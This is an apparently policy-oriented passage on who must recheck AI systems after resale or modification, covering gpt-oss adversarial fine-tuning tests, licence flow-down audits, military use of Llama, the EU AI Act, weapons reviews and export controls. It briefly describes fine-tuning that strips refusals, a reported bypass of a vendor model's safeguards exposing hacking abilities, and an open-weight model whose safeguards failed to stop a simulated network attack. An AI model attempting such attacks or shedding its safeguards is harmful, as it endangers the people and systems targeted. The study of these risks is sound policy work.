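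One biology test shows why refusal rates can't support such a claim. The published model scored zero on long written questions because it refused to answer them. The maliciously fine-tuned version beat OpenAI's rough baseline for human experts. The knowledge was already in the published model's weights, so its score of zero didn't show what a determined user could extract from them.

The method's weak point is that testers can't try every possible version of the model, so the true worst case may score higher than any they test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more varied training data or better supporting software might have produced a more dangerous model. The budget also limits the method. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the method, notes that OpenAI's scenario excluded a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes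 the result. Attackers could start from that version, with much of the expensive work already done.

The outside review was also limited. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI did not disclose its thresholds for "High" capability in biology, so outsiders can't check C*. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's published review, though METR reports that its conclusions did not change.

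Even this imperfect test was unusual. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing maliciously modified versions before release. They reported more than 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month. OpenAI can't recall those copies if someone finds a better way to modify the model, so the assurance weakens as attackers' tools improve.

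OpenAI also relied on a comparison with models that were already available. On most biology tests, some existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so an attacker would have gained little from the release. The comparison was fairly cautious in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues did not make hostile versions of the rival models, which might have scored higher. The argument is reasonable for a single release but weaker for a series. If ten developers in turn each publish a model 2 points more capable than the last, each can truthfully describe the added risk as small, but the tenth model is 20 points above the starting point. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and want developers to consider the absolute level of risk too.

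The comparison doesn't help with accidental loss of safety training. A school that gives pupils a homework assistant built on a derivative needs to know whether it will give a child instructions for self-harm. That doesn't depend on which other models are available, and tests for biological weapons and hacking don't measure it.

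## Do licences, use policies and model cards reach the next user?

A school that can't run such tests could still read the base model developer's use policy, which lists forbidden uses, and its model card, which contains warnings. But the school probably bought its homework assistant from a software company, which may have started from somebody else's modified version of the model. The school will see the original documents only if everyone in between passed them on.

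### Google's flow-down clause

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which covers its earlier open-weight Gemma models, shows how use restrictions should reach the next user. It makes a list of forbidden uses, published on a separate web page, part of the licence. Anyone who uses, changes or shares one of these models accepts both the licence and the list.

Under the flow-down clause, if the software company fine-tunes Gemma and sells the result to the school, it must include Google's use restrictions in its contract with the school as an enforceable provision. It must also tell the school that the restrictions apply, hand over a copy of Google's agreement, mark any files it has changed and include a short notice pointing to the terms. If the school gives the model to a neighbouring school, it takes on the same duties. Google's definitions also cover a company that keeps the model on its own servers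 and sells access, and a new model trained to imitate Gemma.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires distributors to supply a copy of the agreement, which includes Meta's use policy by reference, but doesn't require them to write the restrictions into their own contracts. They must also display the words "Built with Llama" and begin the name of any derivative model with "Llama". The naming rule is a sensible backup, because a school that never received the agreement can still tell from the model's name whose terms to look up.

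Responsible AI licences (RAILs) are standard licences that any developer can adopt. They let people download and change a model but ban certain harmful uses, and makers of derivatives must generally keep the bans, according to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026). This requirement resembles copyleft, an older type of software licence under which anyone who publishes a modified version must use the same licence.

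Neither Google's conditions nor Meta's require a distributor to pass on the model card. The clauses restrict how the school may use the model, but they do not cover what the developer learned about how it fails.

### From the model to the application

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest audit of what happens to licences in practice. It covers about 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models, and about 136,000 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that run one of the models. It compared each model's licence with the licences in the projects that run it, and found a conflict in 35.5% of these pairings. In nearly all the conflicts, the project had replaced a restrictive licence with a permissive one such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which allows any use as long as people who share the work keep the licence text and copyright notice.

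That percentage is a share of 362,424 links between a model and a project where both licences were known, not of 1.6 million models. The licences conflicted in 128,568 of those links. The models all came from a group of about 9,100 popular ones, and the search covered only Python code.

The 35.5% figure also includes many models whose licences were permissive to begin with and so had few terms to lose. Licences written specially for AI models, such as Meta's and the RAILs, fared far worse, with only 0.4% of the projects keeping them.

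These figures depend heavily on what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues found conflict rates of 1.1% and 3.2% when they applied two older sets of rules. Those rules were not designed for bans on particular uses, so they probably miss many conflicts. The new rules, though, are based on the assumption that an application must include the model's licence terms even if its own code has a different licence. That is fair when the application comes with the weights, but public projects typically contain only a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face when somebody runs the program. The Llama 3.2 duties apply to people who distribute the model or a product containing it, and it is debatable whether publishing such a project counts as either.

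The 0.4% therefore means that someone who reads only the project's own licence will almost never learn about the model's restrictions, not that 99.6% of these developers broke the law.

A follow-up by the same group, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. It found that 4.2% of AI-specific licences were kept in the step from model to application. That is ten times the earlier figure, so neither number is precise, but both are very low. StarCoder, a widely used coding model, has an AI-specific licence, and 314 of the 321 applications that used it and declared a recognisable licence had dropped its terms.

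Copyleft licences survived the same step 39% of the time. For decades, software developers have had tools that scan a project and warn about copyleft code, but no comparable tools exist for models taken from Hugging Face into an application. Much of the loss therefore probably comes from ignorance rather than defiance. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, found some support for this in public discussions about licences. Questions about what a licence means made up 21% of the discussions about language models and 4% of those about ordinary software. They also reported 60 licence conflicts to developers, who had confirmed 11 and fixed eight by the time of writing.

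Permissive licences had a much higher survival rate from dataset to application, at 95.1%, but that figure counts a developer who chose MIT out of habit, without reading anything, as having preserved the licence. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether developers had kept the copyright notice. Of 2,104 applications linked to models that included both a notice and the full licence text, only 121 (5.75%) contained the notice. If developers rarely keep a one-line notice, they are unlikely to keep a list of forbidden uses.

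The same study found that 95.8% of models with a permissive label lacked the full licence text. The researchers found missing paperwork, not labels that the owners would disown, although the term "permissive washing" suggests fraud. The missing text is still a problem for downstream users, because nobody can pass on a licence text that was never included.

### From parent model to child

When one model on Hugging Face is derived from another, the licence usually stays the same. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models and found that the licence differed in 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs. Most changes went from restrictive company licences towards permissive or copyleft ones. When Gemma's licence changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains the restrictions that Google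 requires every distributor to pass on. Many of the 85% of pairs that matched started with a permissive licence, so that figure doesn't show how often restrictive licences are kept.

On average, a parent model's card was about twice as long as its derivative's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording marks them as automatically generated.

Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, so a derivative's card that copies its parent's safety scores may mislead people more than a shorter card that leaves them out. Ideally, the derivative's card would keep the parent's warnings and forbidden uses but replace its test results with new ones. We can't tell from card length how many developers do that, but the automatic text is a bad sign because a template can't supply new test results.

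### Losses over several handovers

Even a fairly good rate of passing terms on leads to large losses over a long chain. If each handover keeps a term with probability r, independently of the others, then the share of chains that still have it after n handovers is:

rⁿ

If a term had an 80% chance of being kept at each handover (an invented figure), about 51% of chains (0.8³) would still have it after three handovers, 33% after five and 11% after ten. For 80% of chains to keep the term through three handovers, the chance at each one would have to be about 93%.

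*Don't Trust the Label* found that AI-specific licences survived 55.8% of the time from dataset to model, but only 4.2% of the time from model to application. If the steps were independent, about 2.3% would survive both. Even if every model developer preserved the licences, that would rise only to 4.2%, so almost all the possible improvement is at the application step.

Real chains also share links, so they are not independent. Laufer and colleagues describe the family of IBM's Granite 3.1 model, which has 146 derivatives. Only two of its 18 direct children have children of their own, so the other 128 derivatives all descend from those two. Whether the 128 can inherit the licence from their parents therefore depends on whether the developers of those two models keep it. A platform with little time for checking should start with models like these two.

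### Llama and the Chinese military

The audits mostly concern people who may not know the rules, but the researchers in a November 2024 Reuters report could easily have looked them up. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reports that six Chinese researchers had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama into a tool called ChatBIT. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 military dialogue records to gather and process intelligence, and hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions.

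Meta's policy forbade use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, responded that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised and broke the policy. Pomfret and Pang noted that Meta had few ways to enforce the policy because its models were public.

Besides ChatBIT, *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to plan the jamming of enemy radar. In one of their simulations, Llama 2 improved the scores for jamming strategies by about 25% to 31%. Cheung calls Meta's restrictions "paper tigers".

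ChatBIT clearly violated the restrictions on purpose, but it is unclear how much harm resulted. Reuters could not confirm the model's capabilities, and the paper did not disclose whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" and questioned how much they could have achieved. She had an interest in playing the episode down, but the dataset was small.

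A better flow-down clause would not have helped, because the researchers named Llama in their own paper and so knew whose model they were using. Flow-down clauses help when users would comply if they knew the terms, but they can't force an unwilling user to comply. Meta's later licences give California courts exclusive jurisdiction over disputes, but that is unlikely to deter a Chinese military academy.

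The following Monday, Meta promoted the use of Llama for US national security, although, as Fortune (2024) pointed out, the licence ruled out military applications. A company can waive its own terms, so this was not a violation, but the licence no longer matched Meta's practice. Someone who received the text with a derivative model would have read a ban on all military use, when Meta objected to only some militaries.

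### Can a developer enforce the terms?

If the software company leaves Google's restrictions out of its contract with the school, it breaks its agreement with Google, and Google could sue it. But the school never agreed to anything with Google, so under contract law alone it would normally have no obligation to Google.

Copyright could close this gap. If Google owns a copyright in the weights, nobody may copy them without permission, and only Google's licence gives that permission, subject to its conditions. The school would then have to follow those conditions even if it had never seen them, as with open-source software licences.

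Copyright probably doesn't cover model weights, because it protects human authorship and a training algorithm sets these numbers. Courts haven't settled the question, but Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, think protection is unlikely. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, describes weights as "neither expressive works nor discrete inventions", which would leave them outside both copyright and patent law. If that is right, use restrictions bind people only through an unbroken series of contracts, and the audits suggest these are rare.

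A contract also requires agreement. Chae and colleagues note that US courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless users had real notice of them. A company's attempt to give notice can still confuse users. On one page for a hosted Google model, NVIDIA lists its own trial terms and model licence, followed by Apache 2.0, the Gemma terms and the Gemma use policy. A teacher could not work out which of the five prevails, though a lawyer might.

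A developer can enforce its licence only if it finds out about a violation. Google may end the licence of anyone who breaks the Gemma terms, and that person must then delete every copy. A company that hosts its model can cut off a customer's service, but Google can't see how people use Gemma on their own computers or check that they have deleted it.

Some lawyers think courts should often refuse to enforce such terms. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that many of them discourage good-faith research, limit competition and give companies copyright-like protection where none should exist. They accept that developers would lose a tool against misuse, but want legislators rather than companies to decide which uses of AI are bad.

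Their objection is strongest against terms that forbid customers to build a competing model, and weaker against bans on uses such as weapons development. But for both kinds of term, a statute has the practical advantage that it would bind the school even if nobody had passed on a document, though it would not bind the PLA.

### The case for permissive licences

Most leading open-weight models have no use policy to pass on to the next user. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 61.4% had permissive licences. They counted only 21.2% as having a use policy. This excludes the policy that the Chinese company Alibaba has written for its Qwen models, because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500, and people who download them are unlikely to come across the policy.

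In April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so the flow-down clause now covers only the older models. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) says the change was made for clarity, because developers already understand the Apache licence and can build on the model without working through "prescriptive terms of service". Google also reports more than 100,000 variants of Gemma, far more than it could realistically police.

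The argument for dropping use restrictions is good as far as enforcement goes. The restrictions impose legal costs on careful companies, which read them, and almost none on people who intend harm. If the terms rarely reach the next user and may not bind that user anyway, a developer gives up little by dropping them.

Chae and colleagues reply that a use policy can work even without court enforcement, because it sets expectations among developers and a site such as Hugging Face can remove models that people repeatedly misuse. They propose attaching a policy to a revised version of the Apache licence and requiring people to acknowledge the safety information before downloading a model. The revised licence would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which forbids restrictions on fields of use, so some developers would avoid it.

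The stronger objection to permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 is that they don't require the software company to tell the school anything about safe use. The school may not care whether Google could sue it, but it needs to know what Google considered too risky to allow.

Hosting sites could pass on that information without relying on a licence. Jewitt and colleagues want Hugging Face and GitHub to display a model's upstream licences automatically and warn developers about conflicts. They estimate that developers could resolve 86% of the conflicts at the application step by choosing a different licence. The sites could also display the original model card, with a warning that its test results apply only to the original model. For developers who can't tolerate violations, Jewitt and colleagues recommend contracts or controlled access to the weights. Either would require publishers to identify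 each user, which most publishers of open weights have chosen not to do.

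## Who must check the system again after a sale or a modification?

A statute can bind the software company that supplied the school's homework assistant even if the company never received a licence. Three bodies of law might require someone to repeat the safety checks after a system gets a new owner or a new purpose. The European Union's AI Act covers civilian products, the law of armed conflict covers weapons, and export control covers sensitive goods and software that cross a border. These laws make different people responsible for the checks, and some systems fall under none of them.

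### When a buyer becomes the provider

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the *provider*, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The Act lists some uses as high-risk, such as marking exams or ranking job applicants. Before selling a system for one of these uses, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight. A company that only uses the system has far fewer duties.

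However, a user or reseller can become the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, this happens if a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that is high-risk. If the school's supplier sold a general chatbot as a tool for marking exams, the supplier would become the provider even without changing the model's weights.

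The original vendor then stops being the provider of that version but must help the new one. It has to share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. A rule like this would have been useful to Germany when it was trying to certify the Euro Hawk. But a vendor owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception protects the maker of a cheap general tool from having to help with medical projects it never wanted. A vendor can invoke it with one sentence in the terms of service, so many probably will, and the new provider will then have to do a full assessment with no right to the vendor's documents.

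It can be hard to tell when a modification is substantial. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, discusses a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis. These changes would probably count as substantial. If the personnel department only lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings menu, it is unclear whether that counts, although the risks may change just as much. Switching off the railway guards' approval step would raise the same question.

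Whether customers must reassess a system depends largely on which settings and uses the vendor's original assessment covered. A broad assessment saves them later work, but if the vendor assessed only one narrow use, they must redo the assessment whenever they use the system in another way.

CERRE also describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The first vendor recalibrates its model on newer patients, as its assessment allowed. The ward alarms may now work worse, though nobody has changed them. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification when judged separately, so it isn't clear that anyone must check the two together.

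None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A company that rebrands an exam-marking tool in December 2026 therefore doesn't have to assess it under the Act. The EU delayed the duties partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and only one had appeared by October 2026.

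### A threshold that almost no fine-tuning reaches

Providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have had to follow separate rules under the Act since August 2025. For models already on the market by then, providers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

Under these rules, a provider must tell companies that build on its model what the model is for, what its limits are and which uses are acceptable. The school needed roughly this information. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of free, open-source models may be exempt, unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". A developer that switches to a permissive licence may therefore avoid a documentation duty as well as the work of enforcing its terms.

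Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Training takes very roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, meaning a word or piece of a word. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and a company then fine-tunes it on 5,000 support conversations of 1,000 tokens each:

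original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations

fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations

The threshold is a third of the computation used to train the original model, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations, so the company could repeat its fine-tuning a million times before reaching it. Yet Guo and colleagues needed only a hundred harmless examples to undo most of one model's refusals. Computation is a poor measure of whether a model's behaviour has changed, though it is a reasonable one for deciding who should write documentation, a task the Commission wanted to spare small developers.

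Even a company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's advice to companies, suggests that vendors and modifiers agree by contract on how to divide the work.

Article 2(3) of the Act, as quoted by Verfassungsblog, exempts AI that companies or governments supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the purpose, so it applies to private contractors as well as armies. It may cover facial recognition that only an intelligence agency uses, but not the same software in an ordinary police station.

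### Each state reviews its own weapons

For weapons, the main duty to check comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

The word "acquires" makes this a duty for buyers too. The Lieber Institute's *Armenia's Military Procurement from India and Article 36* concludes that Armenia must carry out its own review of the arms it buys abroad, whatever the exporter's lawyers decided. The drafters included acquisition to cover such purchases.

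An exporter's legal review may not be enough for the buyer. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a reviewing authority applies the rules that bind its own state. States have joined different treaties, so if the exporter has not joined the ban on cluster munitions, its lawyers might approve a weapon that the buyer is forbidden even to possess.

The review also covers only the weapon's normal or expected use. Suppose an exporter approves an autonomous weapon for attacking warships on the open sea, where few civilian vessels could be mistaken for them, but the buyer plans to use it in a busy port. The exporter's lawyers had no reason to consider the port, because under the ICRC's commentary a state isn't expected to foresee every possible misuse. Their conclusion may be correct, but it doesn't cover the buyer's planned use.

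Modified weapons need a review as well. ICRC (2016) reports that the Belgian armed forces review every weapon new to their own arsenal, as well as weapons they already have if a modification, even an added accessory, alters how they function.

The duty to conduct a legal review is the strongest of these duties on paper, but it has large gaps. It formally binds only states that have joined the protocol. Ethiopia has joined, but Turkey, which makes the TB2, has not. The protocol also doesn't require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders usually can't tell whether one took place. Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) argues that reviews are essential but insufficient, partly because they are a procedure and set no new limits. A state can follow the procedure and still approve a system that misidentifies people, if it judges that existing law permits the system's use.

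Some military AI may never get a review. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* notes that states have to decide which applications to review. Autonomous weapons clearly qualify, but software that only suggests targets to an officer is harder to classify, even though a mistaken identification led to the deaths at Tudun Biri.

The United States has not joined the protocol but has its own rules for autonomous weapons, in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Senior officials must review such a weapon before development starts and again before troops receive it, as ARROWS's *Legal aspects of the development of weapon systems with artificial intelligence* describes. For sales abroad, the 2023 version of the directive refers officials to the Pentagon's existing procedures on technology security and foreign disclosure, which mostly cover what American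 technology and secrets a foreign government may receive. The directive does not make the buyer repeat either review, so a weapon could pass both on the assumption that American crews would use it under American rules, then be sold to a foreign force with its own crews and rules.

### The exporter's own risk assessment

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires the exporting state to assess, before it approves a sale, whether the buyer could use the arms to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. The state must refuse the sale if an "overriding" risk remains after any safeguards. It must also assess the risk that the arms will be diverted to an unauthorised holder, and try to prevent this.

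The exporter's assessment can't replace the buyer's weapons review, because it covers the buyer's likely conduct, while the review covers the weapon and its planned use. For example, a law-abiding army might buy a targeting system that can't tell farm trucks in the army's own country from military trucks. The exporter would rightly find little risk of deliberate abuse, but nobody would have checked whether the system could tell the trucks apart.

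The treaty is also weak after delivery. If an exporter learns something worrying after approving a sale, the treaty only encourages it to reassess. Its list covers physical arms, such as combat aircraft and missiles, along with ammunition and certain parts, but names no software. Geneva Academy's *The Arms Trade and International Law* (2026) argues, more fundamentally, that governments license arms sales and often have their own interest in them, so neither they nor the companies press hard for accountability.

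### Why export controls miss many models

Export controls can cover software, at least in principle. Governments list military items and *dual-use* items, which have both civilian and military uses, and exporters need a licence for anything listed. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has analysed how these lists apply to AI.

A model may count as software or as technology. Software needs a licence if a list names it, or if somebody "specially designed or modified" it for developing, producing or using a listed item. A model that guides a particular missile would therefore need one. Technology, which here means specific information, needs a licence only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance that put that item on the list. A standard learning algorithm usually isn't "required" in this sense, because people use it for many purposes, from spam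 filters to weapons.

Most models were not built for any item on an export control list, so the controls do not cover them. SIPRI suggests checking the training data for signs of intent, since thousands of labelled pictures of tanks strongly suggest a military purpose. This works best for arms makers that prepare their own data, but badly for off-the-shelf models that an army can use as they are.

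Software and information "in the public domain" are also generally exempt. A company may therefore need a licence to sell a model privately to one foreign customer, but not to post similar weights online for everyone. The exemption protects open research, but it also removes the check from models whose developers know the least about who is using them.

Governments also have catch-all controls for unlisted items. According to SIPRI, the international standards for these controls cover items destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and for military uses in countries under a UN arms embargo. They don't cover conventional military use in countries without an embargo. The controls are also hard to enforce, because files cross borders without passing through customs and some researchers don't realise they are exporters.

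### Looser rules for American drones

The United States was relaxing these rules for drones while governments worked out how to apply them to AI. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary arrangement among 35 states. Its strictest category includes drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and members are supposed to refuse nearly all such exports. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would instead review drone sales much as it reviews sales of crewed fighter aircraft (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). Reuters reported that this would make it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones.

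The change was smaller than it may seem. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) notes that a 2020 policy had already lifted the presumption of refusal for drones that fly slower than 800 km/h. US law still forbids buyers to pass on American arms without permission. The Missile Technology Control Regime was designed to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so its limits concern range and payload. The TB2, which carries about 150 kg, was never in its strictest category.

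In August 2026 the Commerce Department eased the export rules for smaller drones. According to the law firm Steptoe, most commercial drones had needed a licence for many destinations because they could fly for 30 minutes or more. The department raised that limit to three hours. Drones below the new limit, with a range under 300 km, can now go to most countries without a licence, though restrictions remain for certain military buyers and for drones with sensitive thermal cameras. The department reasoned that many of these abilities are now sold worldwide, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

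The department also made it easier for a drone to count as military. A maker that adds even a minor feature for a military customer, one that a civilian version would lack, should check whether the stricter rules for military aircraft apply. Fewer civilian drones now need a licence, but a small modification can make a licence necessary again.

### The licence demand for Mythos and Fable

The United States briefly applied export controls to AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Reuters reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department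 Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had warned officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards and access their full hacking abilities.

Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

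On 26 June the department exempted a list of approved Mythos 5 users after deciding that suitable safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, after 18 days, it dropped the licence demand in its 12 June letter for both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's statement that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn".

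The demand's legal basis was doubtful. For years the department had advised companies that using software on somebody else's computer is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user of Fable sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights or the code. The government's best reply is probably that a rival could collect enough answers to train a copy. The essay doubts this argument because US rules don't treat the release of a finished program to a foreigner inside the country as an export, even though an expert could laboriously work out its source code. One customer sued on 23 June, a week before the withdrawal. S&P Global (2026) reports an official's testimony that other agencies did not review the demand and that no such review was needed.

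This episode did not require anyone to test either model for a new user or a new task. The licence demand only governed who could have access. It also applied to models that never left the vendor's control, while a published model might have been exempt. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that no letter to an American vendor could restrict. In a British and American government test on a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

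### A road-traffic model on an army's drone

An invented case shows how these laws apply together. A Dutch company sells road planners a vision model that counts cars and lorries in aerial photographs. A Spanish reseller licenses the model, fine-tunes it on 20,000 pictures of military trucks, and sells the result to an army outside the EU. The army installs it on an armed drone, where it draws a box around each likely military vehicle on the crew's screen. Many farmers in the area where the army is fighting drive old army trucks.

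| | EU AI Act | Weapons law | Export control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch vendor | No duty for the military version | No duty to review | Probably no licence |
| Spanish reseller | No duty, because the new version is exclusively military | No duty to review | Probably needs a licence |
| Foreign army | No duty | Its state must review, if it has joined the protocol | Must keep any promises it made about use |

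Counting cars for planners is not on the Act's high-risk list. The model produces no text, images or video, so it would not normally count as general-purpose either. If the reseller had adapted the model for a civilian use on the high-risk list, the reseller would become the provider once those rules apply, and the Dutch company might have to help. Because the customer is an army, nobody has to assess the model under the Act.

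The original model was not specially designed for any weapon, and if the Dutch company has published it, the public-domain exemption probably covers it too. But the reseller's version was trained on pictures of military trucks and modified to work on an armed drone, so Spain's licensing authority would probably treat it as military software. The authority would look at the army's record and the risk of diversion, but it would have no particular reason to ask about farmers.

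Only the buyer's weapons review could be expected to catch the problem. The reviewers would need to know how often the model marks a farmer's truck as military. The Dutch figures come from European roads and the reseller's from its own pictures, so the army would have to collect local images and run a trial large enough to measure rare errors. The army might skip the review altogether, reasoning that it already owns the drone and has only added a display.

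If the army instead downloads the Dutch model from a public website and fine-tunes it itself, no reseller exports anything, so there is not even an export licence. The weapons review is then the only check left, and the army that wants the software also decides whether it is acceptable.

### Vendor, modifier or buyer?

No single company or government knows all the conditions on which an assurance depends. This makes it harder to apply the usual economic argument that a duty should go to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

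The vendor knows the original system best. It has the training data and usually the most money, and one good test can serve thousands of customers. A vendor that is responsible for later harm also has a reason to design a safer product. But the Dutch company has never heard of the farmers, and if the law made it responsible for every later use, it would probably stop selling to small customers or forbid all changes in its terms. An open-weight developer might stop publishing its models. Requiring the vendor to check again makes most sense for claims that hold no matter who has the model, like the one OpenAI tested by making hostile versions of gpt-oss.

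The argument for making the modifier recheck the system is that it knows what it changed and can test before it sells. The AI Act mostly takes this approach, which is fair to a vendor whose product someone else has altered. But modifiers are often small and can't see the original training data, so they can realistically meet this duty only if the vendor has to share what it knows. It therefore matters a great deal that a vendor can avoid Article 25's duty to share information with a one-sentence statement.

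The buyer knows its own crews, terrain and orders, and only the buyer is still there when the system is moved to a new task two years later. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, argues that most states will buy military AI rather than develop it, so they urgently need the skills to evaluate it. She wants buyers to find out who controls remote updates, which government the supplier answers to and what inspection rights they have. A state that doesn't may think it is buying a capability when it is "importing dependency".

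Her argument also shows why relying on the buyer is a weak safeguard. The states that most need a careful review often have the fewest people able to carry one out. And when a force attacks civilians on purpose, its own lawyers won't stop it, so the only useful check is the exporter's refusal to sell.

For everybody else, the buyer should make the final decision on whether a system is fit for the buyer's own use, and the vendor and modifier should have to supply the evidence, with no opt-out. An exporting government could help by refusing a licence until the buyer shows that it has done its weapons review. Many armies would object to showing that review to a foreign government, though they could disclose the test conditions and error rates without revealing their plans.

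## Does end-use monitoring show how a system is used?

An exporting government can allow the sale of a targeting system on the condition that the buying army promises to use it only against military vehicles. End-use monitoring means checking after delivery whether a buyer keeps, secures and uses an item as agreed. The United States has the best-documented monitoring system because its own auditors repeatedly publish criticisms of it. American inspectors can often establish whether a buyer still has a weapon, but they rarely learn how the buyer uses it.

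### Golden Sentry and Blue Lantern

Governments that receive American weapons must use them only for agreed purposes, get permission before transferring them to anyone else, and guard them properly. Under US law, a substantial violation of any of these limits can make a country ineligible for further sales.

The Pentagon monitors government-to-government sales through a programme called Golden Sentry, and US embassy staff do most of the checks. For *routine* monitoring, they must check at least one American item each quarter, which they do while on other official business. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) describes an official who noticed markings on some vehicles and realised that the army might have moved them to an unauthorised unit. *Enhanced* monitoring is for sensitive items such as certain missiles and night-vision devices. Once a year, staff inspect the storage site and check the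 items' serial numbers against a list. One official told GAO that he also examined the seals on missile containers, and looked for tampering if a seal was broken.

The State Department monitors sales by American companies through a separate programme, Blue Lantern. Its staff check buyers before licensing, before shipment or after delivery. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, Blue Lantern staff started more than 390 checks in 82 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, and 27% of closed cases were unfavourable. Staff use a watch list of about 295,000 names to help choose cases, so the rate among ordinary buyers is probably lower. The most common problem was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. In 20 others, staff couldn't confirm that anyone had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they couldn't confirm that the foreign company existed. These problems are good reasons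 to stop a sale, but they don't concern how a buyer used a weapon.

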